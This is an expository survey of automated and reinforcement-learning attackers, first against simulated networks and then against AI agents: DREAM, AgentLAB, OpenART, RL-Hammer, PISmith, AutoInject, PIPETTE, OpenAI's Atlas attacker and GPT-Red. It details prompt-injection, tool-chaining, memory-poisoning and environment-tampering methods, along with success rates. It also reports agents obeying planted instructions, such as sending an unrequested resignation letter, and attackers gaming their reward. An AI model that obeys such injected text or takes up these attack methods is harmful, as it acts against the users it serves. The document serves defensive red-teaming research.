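Zhou and colleagues trained attackers on machines with 20 different flaws and made three altered versions of each machine for testing. They compared GAP with ordinary PPO and with April, an earlier system by many of the same researchers. A successful break-in earned 1,000 points.

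| Method | Drop in average reward on altered machines | Altered machines broken into |
|---|---|---|
| April | 990 | 14% |
| PPO | 624 | 44% |
| GAP, 3 training versions | 172 | 83% |
| GAP, 5 training versions | 52 | 92% |
| GAP, 8 training versions | 61 | 91% |

All the methods did well on the original machines, so the differences between them come from the alterations. Five training versions were enough, since adding three more made no real difference. The experiment does not show how much meta-learning contributed, because PPO and April trained only on the original machines. Ordinary PPO might have done nearly as well if it had trained on the same generated versions.

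GAP works less well when the new machine has a different flaw from those in training. The attacker then has to train again, though its earlier practice cut the average training time by about 40%, from 4,045 seconds to 2,429. Every test involved a single machine. The attacker had to gather information and choose the right exploit from up to 1,000, but never had to use one machine to reach another. GAP is therefore good evidence that varied training stops an attacker from relying on irrelevant details, but it provides little evidence about long attacks.

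### Results on unseen networks in NASimJax

Simon and colleagues tested longer attacks on networks that the attacker had not seen. They varied the density of the networks, which is how likely any two parts are to be connected. Attacks are longer in dense networks than in sparse ones because the attacker can reach most of the machines and has far more to explore. They trained each policy at one density and tested it at five, with 50 networks at each density.

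On networks of 16 machines, neither the density nor the training method made much difference. On networks of 26 or 40 machines, every method did best after training on the sparsest networks, even when the test networks were much denser. Simon and colleagues explain that sparse networks provide easy cases first, so the attacker can learn short attacks before it encounters long ones.

Domain randomisation, which here means generating a new random network for every episode, did badly when the training networks were dense. With 26 machines, it solved only about 29% of test networks on average, and about 19% when the attacker had a built-in memory. Three other methods stored useful training networks and returned to those on which the policy seemed to have the most room for improvement. With the same kind of memory and the same dense training, all three solved more than 90%.

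These methods also did better with 40 machines. After training on the densest networks, the best solved about 72% and the worst about 31%. The earlier figures of 15% and 37% came from domain randomisation, so they probably understate what reinforcement learning can do at this size. The choice of training networks seems to matter at least as much as the amount of training.

Only the density changed between training and testing. The number of machines, the share of machines with flaws and the types of flaw stayed the same, and there was no defender. Simon and colleagues leave open whether these policies would work on a real company network, and nobody has yet shown that they do.

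Language models offer a way around much of this problem. Their general knowledge of networks does not depend on any one set of addresses. In the test with changed addresses, Ondřej and colleagues also prompted gpt-oss-120b, a language model they had not trained on the game, with the rules, the current state of the attack and the last ten actions. Attackers using this model had the highest success rate on the unseen version, ahead of every policy trained only in the simulator. However, they needed much more computing power for each decision and sometimes repeated an action or requested invalid ones. In the CheckMate tests, Claude Code also broke into unfamiliar targets without special training.

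### What carries over to AI agents

The treatment of delayed reward also applies well to attacks on AI agents, which may need steps that achieve nothing by themselves, such as creating the archive in the example of the lost patent application. If the attacker is rewarded only when the last copy disappears, a method such as Q-learning can still assign some of the credit to the first request, given enough successful episodes.

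Rewards for partial progress are harder to transfer to AI agents. On a network, discovering or taking over another machine is nearly always useful, so a simulator can reward it without knowing the rest of the attack. Creating an archive helps an attacker only as part of a particular plan. To reward that step, a tester would already have to know the plan, but the test is meant to find unknown plans.

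The fixed list of actions used in network attacks does not carry over to attacks on language models. The largest network in the NASimJax tests had 640 actions. The network with changed addresses had 1,034, and Ondřej and colleagues estimate that only 10 to 100 of them were valid at any one step. A policy can score every action on such a list and pick the highest. An attacker of a language model acts by writing text, and even with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10⁶⁰ possible 20-word messages. No program can score them all or identify the valid ones in advance. A tester could restrict the attacker to a list of prepared messages, but the attacker could then only rearrange what someone had already written. To find new wording, the attacker has to produce text itself, so researchers who train attackers against AI agents usually start with a language model.

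## Planning chains of attack steps against AI agents

A program can also search for a chain of attack steps during the test, without training an attacker first. DREAM, AgentLAB and OpenART, three systems published between December 2025 and August 2026, do this against AI agents. Most of the agents they attacked failed often. It is less clear how much the planning contributed, because five successful steps in a row may be separate attacks rather than a chain in which each step depends on the last.

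### Actions, preconditions and effects for an agent

In a plan to attack a network, each action is an exploit whose preconditions are facts such as "machine A can reach machine B". In a plan to attack an AI agent, each action is a message to the agent or a change to something it will read, such as a document or an entry in its memory.

Some preconditions carry over easily to AI agents. For example, a request about a particular customer may need that customer's account number, which an earlier step can supply. Other preconditions concern whether the model will comply with a request, which nobody can write down in advance as a fact about the system.

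The effects of an attack step are also uncertain, so the planner has to send the message, read the result and work out what changed, as CheckMate does after a scan.

The three systems differ in when they replan. DREAM chooses each step after seeing the response to the previous one. OpenART changes the agent's surroundings, lets the agent finish the task, and uses the score to plan the next attempt. AgentLAB uses both approaches, depending on the type of attack.

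### DREAM

DREAM, released in December 2025 and later revised under a new title, assembles chains from a library of 1,986 single-step attacks. Language models generated the library for 349 simulated environments taken from an existing safety benchmark. Each entry lists the information its step needs.

Each step in the library gathers information, sets up later steps, or exploits the result. About 65% are exploit steps and only 7% are setup steps. A search can therefore build a high-scoring chain largely from steps that would do harm by themselves.

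DREAM records what it learns during an attack in a graph that covers all the environments, so a customer number found in one environment remains available in every other. The graph serves as DREAM's belief state, although it is closer to CheckMate's growing list of facts than to the probabilities in a POMDP.

To choose the next step, the program first searches the library for attacks related to what it already knows. It groups the results and keeps the most promising group. It then scores each candidate with a weighted sum of three terms:

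- the step's own estimated impact and likelihood of success;
- the share of the information it needs that the attacker already has;
- a bonus for a tactical advance, such as reaching a new environment.

The second term is the one that links steps into chains. If *b* is the belief state and *a* the candidate step, it equals

|keys(*b*) ∩ req(*a*)| / |req(*a*)|,

where keys(*b*) are the types of information in the store and req(*a*) are those that the step requires. A step that needs four pieces of information, three of them known, scores 0.75.

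The program sends the highest-scoring step to the target and evaluates the response. Only a successful step adds new facts to the store. If a line of attack keeps failing, the program returns to an earlier decision and tries another candidate, so the process is a tree search.

The planner prefers steps whose required information is already known, but it can still choose a step with missing information if the step's estimated impact or bonus is high enough. A classical planner would exclude that step. The store also depends on a language model, which maintains the state of the sandbox by inferring what happened from each response. If the model misreads a response, later steps rely on an event that never took place.

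#### Success rates on 12 models

DREAM's planner ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and generated 100 chains, of two to five steps, against an agent built on each of 12 models. Over 68% of long chains succeeded. Attack success rates ranged from 24% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 83% against Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and were above 70% against eight of the 12 models. Newer models have since replaced most of these models.

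Each of these rates is the share of attempted steps that succeeded, including attempts that the program abandoned when it backtracked. The 12 rates average 67.5%, so the headline figure probably counts steps as well. The success rate for whole chains can be much lower. If each step worked 70% of the time and the attacker had one try at each, only about 17% of five-step chains would succeed (0.7⁵). DREAM's chains should do better than that because it can try alternatives, but a rate per step cannot show by how much.

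DREAM also tested a simple defence by explicitly instructing an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash to refuse harmful requests. The attack success rate rose from 76% to 83%. Three runs without the instructions had stayed between 75% and 77%, so the rise may well be real. DREAM suggests that a long attack weakens the effect of instructions given at the start. Showing this would require evidence that the instructions helped on early steps and stopped helping on later ones.

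#### Where the factor of 4.8 comes from

The other main result is that five-step attacks across five environments were 4.8 times as severe as a static estimate. The designers call this a "domino effect", in which each step makes the next more powerful.

DREAM scores a chain by adding up the rewards for its steps:

Score = *R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …

*R* is the reward for a step, based on its success and impact, and γ is the discount factor. The static estimate for a chain of *n* steps is 1.19ⁿ, so the estimate for five steps is 2.39, only twice that for a single step.

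The static estimate is a low baseline. Five unrelated steps worth 1.19 each would total 5.95 before discounting, which is 2.5 times that estimate. Addition alone could therefore explain a factor of up to 2.5, leaving a factor of about 1.9 for everything else.

The published test statistics are medians across the models, so one can work back from them to the typical scores:

| Steps in chain | Static estimate | Typical score | Ratio | Score per step |
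|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.03 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 3.20 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 4.80 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.01 | 7.29 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.39 | 11.38 | 4.8 | 2.3 |

The ratio of 4.8 applies to five-step chains in general. For chains that also crossed five environments, the same calculation gives 4.5, based on ten models.

The single-step score is low partly because it includes first attempts that failed, so two-step chains may be a fairer baseline. At their rate of 1.6 per step, five steps would total 8.0, or 3.4 times the static estimate, which reduces the unexplained factor to 1.4. The third step adds exactly what simple addition predicts, and only the fourth and fifth add more.

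Those later steps may score higher because earlier ones made them possible, because long chains contain more high-impact steps, or because chains grew longest where the target was weakest. All 12 models reportedly exceeded the static estimate at every length from two to five, with *p* < 0.001. But two unrelated steps worth 1.19 each would total 2.38, which also exceeds the static estimate of 1.42, so the test cannot distinguish steps that enable later ones from unrelated steps whose scores add up.

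When the designers tried other planning models, scores still rose with chain length, as a running total normally would, but they rose more steeply with more capable planners. That difference is better evidence than the rise itself that the choice of steps matters, though a capable planner might simply pick stronger steps.

A failed attack provides some of the clearest evidence that later steps can depend on earlier ones. Its first two steps succeeded and gave the attacker a list of employee IDs. The next eight attempts failed, mainly because the remaining systems required fingerprints or face scans, which a text ID couldn't replace. In a successful chain, the fourth step used a patient number from the first. The fifth step had no stated need for anything learned earlier, but its reward still counted towards the total.

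### AgentLAB

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) presents a benchmark of 644 malicious tasks in 28 environments. The environments come from earlier benchmarks, including AgentDojo and a simulated online shop. The tasks cover five types of attack, two by a malicious user and three by someone who controls part of what the agent reads.

| Attack | Attacker | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | User | Persuade the agent, over several messages, to carry out a harmful task |
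| Tool chaining | User | Obtain the harmful result through tool calls that each look harmless |
| Objective drifting | Environment | Gradually replace the user's goal with another |
| Task injection | Environment | Add a harmful task to the user's own |
| Memory poisoning | Environment | Store false information that affects a later session |

The same set of language models runs all five. A planner analyses the malicious task and proposes a strategy, an attacker writes the text and revises it in response to what the agent does, and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. For some attacks, a verifier also checks the plan by running its tool calls in the environment. The planner and judge use OpenAI's GPT-5.1. By default, the attacker is a small open model with its safety training removed.

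Jiang and colleagues tested agents built on six models. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the attacker fully achieved the malicious goal:

| Model | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining | Objective drifting | Task injection | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1 | 96.3 | 92.2 | 93.1 | 48.0 |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.3 | 90.4 | 67.4 | 86.6 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 | 94.1 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 63.3 |
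| GPT-5.1 | 59.8 | 94.6 | 73.7 | 21.5 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2 | 95.9 | 15.8 | 43.1 | 67.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 27.2 | 73.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 38.8 |

They give GPT-5.1 an overall rate of 69.9%, but its five rates average 60.2%. For the other models, the overall rate matches the average.

Tool chaining was the most successful attack on every model. Task injection never worked on Claude 4.5 Sonnet and objective drifting rarely did, but tool chaining worked in almost three-quarters of cases. Jiang and colleagues explain that the model's safeguards resist direct persuasion but miss a harmful task when it is split into harmless pieces.

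However, tool chaining could take up to 20 turns, while intent hijacking was limited to seven. Successful tool-chaining attacks against Qwen-3 took 8.5 turns on average, so the different limits may explain some of the gap between the two attacks.

Each model also needs a control in which it is asked to perform each task in a single request. Jiang and colleagues confirmed that the tasks were malicious by checking that GPT-5.1 consistently refused them. But Qwen-3 or Llama-3.1 may still perform some of those tasks when asked directly, and the failure would then be wrongly attributed to the multi-step attack.

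#### Comparison with a one-shot attack

For task injection, Jiang and colleagues directly compared their method with a standard attack from AgentDojo, which plants a single message telling the agent to put the malicious task first.

| Model | Long attack | One-shot attack | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 86.8% | 50.7% | 36.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.5% | 2.1% | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 62.5% | 17.4 |
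| Qwen-3 | 93.1% | 81.9% | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1% | 41.0% | 2.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

The long attack did better on five of the six models. The most interesting result is on GPT-5.1, which almost always resisted the single message. But length wasn't the only difference between the attacks. The long attack's program could monitor the agent's tool calls and reasoning, rewrite the planted text over five rounds, and reuse examples that had worked in other cases, while the single message was a fixed template. A single-message attack with the same feedback and number of rewrites would have been a fairer comparison.

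Two further tests varied the number of turns and the number of rewriting steps. Attack success rose with both, but more steeply with turns. The success rate of task injection against GPT-4o rose from 0% at zero turns to about 80% at five. An attacker can use an extra turn either to take another step in a plan or just to try again, and these curves do not separate the effects of the two.

In tests by Jiang and colleagues, defences built for one-shot attacks worked well against some long attacks and poorly against others. These results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion, which is that such defences do not transfer reliably to long attacks. A classifier that looks for malicious instructions in tool results cut the success rate of task injection from 93.1% to 6.9% on Qwen-3, and from 79.9% to 12.7% on GPT-4o. It did much less against memory poisoning, where the rate on Qwen-3 fell only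 from 48.0% to 41.2%. Reminding Claude 4.5 Sonnet of its safety rules cut intent hijacking from 27.2% to 6.9%, but tool chaining still worked 57.9% of the time. Several of the defences thus stopped long attacks that contained openly suspicious text, but chains of harmless-looking requests were harder to stop.

### OpenART

*OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's task and the hidden test for harm fixed. The attacker can change only the agent's surroundings and never talks to the agent. Depending on the agent's software, it can alter up to eight things: workspace files, standing instructions, add-on skills, tools, MCP servers, short-term memory, stored plans and long-term memory.

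The system, published in August, includes 10,513 scenarios in 50 fields, such as banking, healthcare and software development. In a typical scenario, an agent has to compile a report from many business records without exposing the protected ones. A program then checks whether protected markers appear in the published output.

The researchers count a median of 97 tool calls for the legitimate work in a scenario, excluding the attack, compared with two for a task in AgentDojo. This length is partly a design choice, because the scenario generator had instructions on how complex to make each workflow.

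#### Paths in a hypergraph

A change to the environment may require several earlier changes. An ordinary graph represents this badly, since an arrow from A to C and another from B to C could mean that either is enough. In a hypergraph, a single edge can lead from one set of nodes to another. An edge from {A, B} to C means that C needs both, similar to an "and" node in MulVAL.

In OpenART's search method, the nodes are subgoals, meaning intermediate conditions that the attacker wants to create in the agent's surroundings. Each edge has a set of prerequisites *H*, a set of results *T*, and a template for the change that should bring the results about. If *q* is the set of subgoals reached so far, an edge is ready when

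*H* ⊆ *q* and *T* contains something not yet in *q*.

The program selects a ready edge, adds its results to *q*, and repeats until it has a complete path. It never removes a subgoal, so it is monotonic, like a logical attack graph.

The path is complete before anything in the environment changes. A language model then turns it into edits, and a filter removes those that the agent's software does not permit. The agent carries out its task in the altered environment and receives a score. The program can therefore count a subgoal as reached even if the filter later removes the edit behind it or the agent never opens the edited file.

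The program uses the score to guide the next round. If an attempt beats the best score so far, the program divides the improvement among the edges on its path. For example, if the best score rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the path has two edges with equal weights, each gets 0.2. The program then updates its estimate of each edge's value with a rule much like Q-learning, and becomes more likely to select edges with high values. It also keeps an archive of the best attacks of different kinds, from which it builds new graphs. The program learns only by updating the edge values and the archive, and the language model does not change.

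Later rounds also receive a summary of what went wrong, including which altered items the agent did not read. This summary can reveal a false assumption about a subgoal, but only after the run has used the path that relied on it.

#### Results on 75 configurations

Chen and colleagues ran 15 agent programs, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on five models each. They counted an attack as successful only if both the checking program and a language model acting as judge confirmed it. The overall attack success rate was 85.0%. The rate for each model ranged from 59.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 94.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 88.5%.

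The software around the model also affected how often attacks succeeded. With Claude Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded 52.5% of the time in OpenClaw and 65.4% in GitHub's Copilot CLI, although both programs completed almost 99% of the original tasks. Testing a model alone would not reveal such differences.

These rates come after repeated attempts, since the search aims for the best score over a set number of rounds. They are not the chance that one altered environment would mislead an agent. The main comparison is fairer than AgentLAB's in this respect, because the baseline had the same budget. It used the same kind of search but could alter only the agent's standing instructions. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the results were:

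| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full search | 94.7% |
| Workspace files only | 92.5% |
| Full search without dividing credit among edges | 92.1% |
| Full search without the archive | 90.8% |
| Standing instructions only | 81.6% |

Most of the full search's advantage over the baseline came from being able to edit workspace files. Coordinating changes across all the surfaces added another 2.2 percentage points. The archive and the division of credit each helped a little. None of the tested versions removed the hypergraph, so the experiment does not show whether tracking prerequisites improved the attacks.

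The advantage over the baseline was larger on complex tasks. On GPT-5.5, it grew from about 2 percentage points in the simplest scenarios to more than 17 in those with the most tool calls or the longest sequences of dependent calls. This is good evidence that tests on short tasks understate the risk from an altered environment, but weaker evidence that planning helps, because longer tasks also give the attacker more to alter and the agent more chances to make mistakes.

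Chen and colleagues also measured the delay between cause and harm in 10,000 runs. The agent typically first used altered material 23% of the way through the run and first produced an unsafe output at 64%. The median gap was 37 actions. A test that ended soon after the agent read the material would have missed many of these failures. Many of the actions in between may have been work the agent would have done anyway, so the attacks did not necessarily have 37 steps.

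### Checking that one step enables the next

An attack plan contains the claims that an earlier step happened and that a later step needed it. The three systems provide different evidence for each claim.

| System | Did the earlier step happen? | Did the later step need it? |
|---|---|---|
| DREAM | A language model infers this from the agent's response | Each step lists the information it needs, but the search can select it without all of that information |
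| AgentLAB | Some attacks run the planned tool calls or check that intermediate calls took place | Clean runs test objective drifting as a whole, but not its separate steps |
| OpenART | The search assumes so when it selects an edge | Three case studies compare runs before and after a set of changes |

AgentLAB provides the best evidence that the steps took place. In tool chaining, the verifier runs the planned calls in the target environment before the attack. A call that refers to a nonexistent file would fail, so the verifier can catch a plan whose steps do not fit together. In task injection, the program examines the agent's record after each run. If the agent did not make the intermediate calls, the program rewrites the text meant to cause them. If the agent made those calls but not the harmful ones, the program rewrites the text for the final stage.

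Neither check shows that the intermediate calls were necessary. In task injection, these calls are meant to make the harmful task seem like a natural continuation of the user's task. The software would usually allow the harmful call without them, so their only effect, if any, is on whether the model makes that call. The only way to tell whether they were necessary is to run the attack without them. When Li, He and colleagues sent only the last request of their STAC chains, the attack usually still worked.

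For objective drifting, Jiang and colleagues do run the agent without the attack. In one example, a shopping agent told to minimise cost bought a shirt for $13.71 in the clean shop and one for $49.99 in the shop with planted text. This comparison supports the claim that the planted text as a whole changed the purchase. It does not show that the effect built up gradually, since the agent saw several planted passages and one of them might have been enough.

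DREAM lists exactly what information an earlier step should supply to a later one. A tester could withhold that information and repeat the later step to check whether the attack needs it. DREAM's search does not run this check and records only that the attacker had the information, so the agent might have complied without it.

OpenART's search has the weakest check during planning, but some of its case studies are informative after the fact. In one, an agent running on GPT-5.5 summarised sensitive records safely in the original environment. After the attacker added one document and modified the report template, the agent published material from seven of eight protected categories. The task and the test for harm were the same both times. In another case, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 followed the same plan in both runs, but a template the plan relied on had changed between them.

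These comparisons suggest that the changes mattered, but two or more items changed at once in each case, so it is unclear whether the attack needed all of them. The attacker also kept trying until something worked, and an agent whose behavior varies between runs might eventually have failed without the last change. Running both environments repeatedly would settle this.

Chen and colleagues describe a stricter control for a different attack, in which a tool keeps its name but sends its output somewhere else. The tester would make every change except the new destination. If the harm disappeared, the new destination must have been necessary for it. They propose this protocol for future experiments and did not include it in their results.

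## Training an attacker model against AI agents

DREAM, AgentLAB and OpenART search for attacks but leave the language model that writes them unchanged. Since 2025, researchers have also trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, so that its successes and failures on earlier tasks improve its later attempts. Trained attackers have beaten defences that stopped almost every ready-made injection, and in a test by OpenAI, one found working attacks in far more scenarios than people did. But they usually learn to write a single strong input, which is a different skill from planning a series of inputs.

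### The training loop

The attacker receives a malicious goal, such as transferring money out of the user's account, and writes a text meant to make the target agent carry it out. A program puts this text where the target will read it, for instance in the result of a tool call, and runs the target on an ordinary user task. The program checks whether the target took the malicious action with the right details, such as the recipient and the amount. The attacker receives a reward of 1 if so and 0 otherwise, and training makes it more likely to write texts like the successful ones.

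Most published attackers learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same goal. The attacker writes a group of texts, and each text *i* gets an advantage

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *r̄*) / σ,

where *rᵢ* is its reward, *r̄* is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Texts with a positive advantage become more likely. If one text in a group of eight works, its advantage is about 2.6, and each of the other seven gets about −0.4.

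If all eight texts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. This happens very often against a well-defended target. If each text has a one in 1,000 chance of working, a group of eight has less than a 1% chance of containing a success (1 − 0.999⁸).

*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a small example of an attacker model improving through training. A user asks an agent to open a recipe page that contains a planted request to transfer $500. An agent running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, ignored the original wording of the request. After 20 passes through its training data, the attacker had learned a wording that worked. The new wording still failed against a version of the agent with extra training to resist injections.

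### When every attempt fails

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) presents an attacker called RL-Hammer. Trained with GRPO alone, it succeeded about 60% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B. Against commercial models and models with built-in defences, its success rate stayed near zero even after long training. Training it first on the weaker Llama model did not help, because it learned tricks that worked only on that model.

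Wen and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against an easy target and a robust one together. The reward is 1 if a text works on both targets, α if it works only on the robust one, 1 − α if it works only on the easy one, and 0 if it works on neither, where α is between 0 and 1. The attacker can learn from the easy target while it is still failing on the robust one, and some of what it learns works on both. They also removed the usual penalty for drifting from the original model's style, and gave no reward to texts in the wrong format, because the attacker otherwise tended to write very long, repetitive ones.

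An attacker trained only on Llama 3.1 8B failed in all 100 test cases against GPT-4o, while one trained on both models succeeded in 98. The highest success rates against GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet were 72% and 77%, although the paper's text claims at least 80% against every target.

These tests used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the agent has only two tools: the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use. AgentDojo is harder because the agent can choose from all the tools in a simulated workplace. On AgentDojo, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 21% and 12% for a ready-made attack. When Wen and colleagues gave the agents the same malicious tasks as if they came from the user, the agents completed only 63% and 40% of them, so RL-Hammer had achieved most of what was possible with these agents.

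The training takes a lot of compute because each target has to run about 99,000 times (310 training cases × 8 texts per case × 40 passes through the data).

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses a single target and changes how the attacker learns from it. They found two problems that compound each other. The attacker copies the details of its few early successes, so its texts become increasingly alike and it stops exploring. Even when it keeps exploring, the many failures in each update outweigh the rare successes.

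PISmith deals with the loss of exploration by adding a bonus for varied word choices, which applies only when variety has fallen below a set level and is largest when successes are rarest. To make rare successes count for more, it multiplies their advantage by

γ = 1 + (γ_max − 1) × (τ − *r̄*) / τ

whenever the average reward *r̄* is below a threshold τ. If γ_max is 5, a success counts almost five times as much when nearly everything fails, three times as much when *r̄* is half of τ, and the normal amount once *r̄* reaches τ.

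Yin and colleagues tested each remedy separately against Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model trained to resist injections:

| Training method | Success rate with one attempt |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 5% |
| GRPO with extra weight on successes | 9% |
| GRPO with the variety bonus | 57% |
| Both remedies (PISmith) | 87% |

The extra weight helped little without the bonus, because an attacker that has stopped exploring has few successes to weight. However, these figures are averages over 13 benchmarks in which a model answers questions or processes documents, none of which tests agents with tools.

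On AgentDojo, PISmith succeeded with one attempt in 62% of cases against GPT-4o-mini and 24% against GPT-5-nano. The best ready-made attacks reached 23% and 2%. With ten attempts per case, the rate against GPT-5-nano rose only to 38%, so all ten attempts failed in most cases. The rate would have been about 94% if every case had the same 24% chance on each attempt (1 − 0.76¹⁰). Training on a wider range of agent tasks raised the GPT-5-nano rates to 52% with one attempt and 75% with ten, which suggests that much of the earlier weakness came from too little variety in training.

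Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, supply an estimated reward when the real one is missing. Their system, AutoInject, keeps the best text so far and asks another language model whether each new text is more likely to work. The probability that this model assigns to the new text becomes part of the reward:

*R* = α*r*_sec + β*r*_util + γ*r*_pref.

Here *r*_sec records whether the attack succeeded, *r*_util records whether the agent also finished the user's task, and *r*_pref is the estimate. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. Two failed texts can now get different rewards, so the attacker can learn from failures. The estimate is only a guess, because the model compares the texts without seeing how the target responded.

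AutoInject trains a new attacker for each combination of a user task and a malicious task, using at most 260 runs of the target. Tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks show how much each part of the method contributed:

| Version | Success against GPT-4.1-nano | Success against GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Without the estimated reward | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Without training the attacker | 88.3% | 19.4% |
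| Without either | 90.5% | 17.4% |

The last version samples many texts from an untrained model and keeps the best. On GPT-4.1-nano, it came within about seven percentage points of the full method, so most of the success came from the number of tries. On the more robust GPT-5-nano, the full method succeeded twice as often as this sampling. It also beat an evolutionary search with the same number of runs, which reached 13.9%. On two small open models, the evolutionary search did about as well as AutoInject. Training an attacker therefore seems to help mainly against targets that ordinary attempts rarely beat.

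### Why attackers repeat themselves

A successful attack normally earns the same reward whether it is new or reused, so the attacker's safest strategy is to repeat what works. Wen and colleagues found that an RL-Hammer attacker tended to settle on one pattern for every malicious goal, although separate training runs could settle on different patterns. When they added rewards for variety, the attacker earned them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant questions, while the underlying attack stayed the same.

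Repetitive attacks are a problem for adversarial training, in which the target learns to resist attacks that have worked on it. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested whether this happens. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith on the same 560 combinations of user task and malicious task, and trained agents on the attacks that succeeded. They then attacked the trained agents with three methods that had played no part in the training, and recorded the highest of the three success rates. They did the same with PIPETTE, their own attacker. The table shows the results for agents built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and trained by reinforcement learning:

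| Source of the training attacks | Training cases broken | Successful texts collected | Highest success rate against the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 27.5% |
| PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| PIPETTE | 70.5% | 8,299 | 20.0% |

PISmith broke twice as many training cases as RL-Hammer, yet the agent trained on its attacks was easier to break than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. He et al. report the same order in three of the four combinations of model and training method. But each test had only 40 cases, and apart from the result in the table, the differences between RL-Hammer and PISmith are only one or two cases. This is good evidence that training against a more successful attacker does not guarantee a more robust agent, but not that PISmith's attacks are generally worse for training.

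PIPETTE pays the attacker extra for new strategies. A language model describes how each successful text redirects the agent, and a program condenses the descriptions into a dictionary of strategies. Each new text then gets an explainability score (ES) between 0 and 1, for how well the known strategies account for it. The extra reward is

*r*_cov = success × (1 − ES),

where success is 1 or 0. A reworded copy of an old attack earns almost nothing extra, and a new strategy earns nothing unless it works. The program updates the dictionary regularly and keeps the old entries, so the attacker cannot collect the bonus again by going back to an earlier trick.

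To measure variety, He and colleagues checked how well each attacker's strategies explained a set of attacks that none of the attackers had seen. In the Qwen3-4B tests, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. A language model assigns these scores, so the attack rates against the trained agents are stronger evidence. Agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks had the lowest rate in all four combinations. PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, so variety may not be the only reason for the lower rates.

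The full system combines these attacks with a new way of training the agent, which gives it feedback on individual words as well as on the final outcome. On Qwen3.6-27B, a larger open model, the system cut the success rate of an evolutionary search from 70% to 5%. The agent completed 92.8% of its ordinary tasks, down from 93.8%.

An attacker can also learn without changes to its own model. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that trained attackers need tens of thousands of runs and often do poorly against a new target. Its system, PIMiner, keeps written strategy files on what worked and what failed, picks the relevant files for each new case, and revises its attack over about ten attempts. It succeeded in 53.3% of 30 AgentDojo cases against GPT-5.1 and 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

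### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained by reinforcement learning to find prompt injections against this agent.

The attacker can send a draft of an attack to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. This record is far more informative than a reward of 0 or 1. For instance, it can show whether the agent overlooked the planted instruction or noticed it and decided to ignore it. The attacker can revise and retest the draft several times before finalizing it. OpenAI does not disclose the agent's reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker has an advantage over a criminal, which raises the chance that the company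 will find a weakness first.

In the example OpenAI published, the attacker places an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent finds the email during this task, treats its instructions as genuine, and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

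OpenAI says the attacker can lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated attacks produced a particular phrase or a single tool call. The post gives no success rates, and the resignation example takes far fewer steps, so it is unclear how often such long attacks worked. Sending a resignation letter the user did not ask for is unacceptable whatever came before it, so the example is not a compositional failure. A rule that the user must approve every outgoing email could have stopped it.

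OpenAI trained a new version of the browser agent against the attacks it had found and released it to all Atlas users.

### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI described a much larger effort of the same kind in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026). The company trained GPT-5.5, then its best model, to attack other models. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, making it the largest safety training run documented at the time.

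#### What GPT-Red may change

OpenAI built the attack scenarios from tasks it already used to train its models, such as searching the web, reading email, calling a developer's functions and editing code. A program interrupts the target partway through a task and lets GPT-Red edit one designated place.

GPT-Red may alter only a single tool response or a few unprivileged files. For example, it could change a market report the user downloaded, but not the file containing the user's standing instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original content of what it may edit. It can test drafts on the target a limited number of times, and it sometimes sees the target's complete record and the probabilities the target assigned to each piece of text.

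An attacker trained this heavily to succeed will try to cheat, for example by changing something that no real outsider could reach. Ordinary programs and language models therefore check each final attack, which may include checking that it has the format the tool would normally return or that it stays within a length limit. An invalid attack gets no reward, regardless of what the target does.

#### Self-play

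In self-play, the attacker and its targets learn at the same time. Each round has six steps:

1. A program picks a task, a target, a malicious goal and a place for the attack.
2. GPT-Red writes drafts, tests them on the target and submits one final attack.
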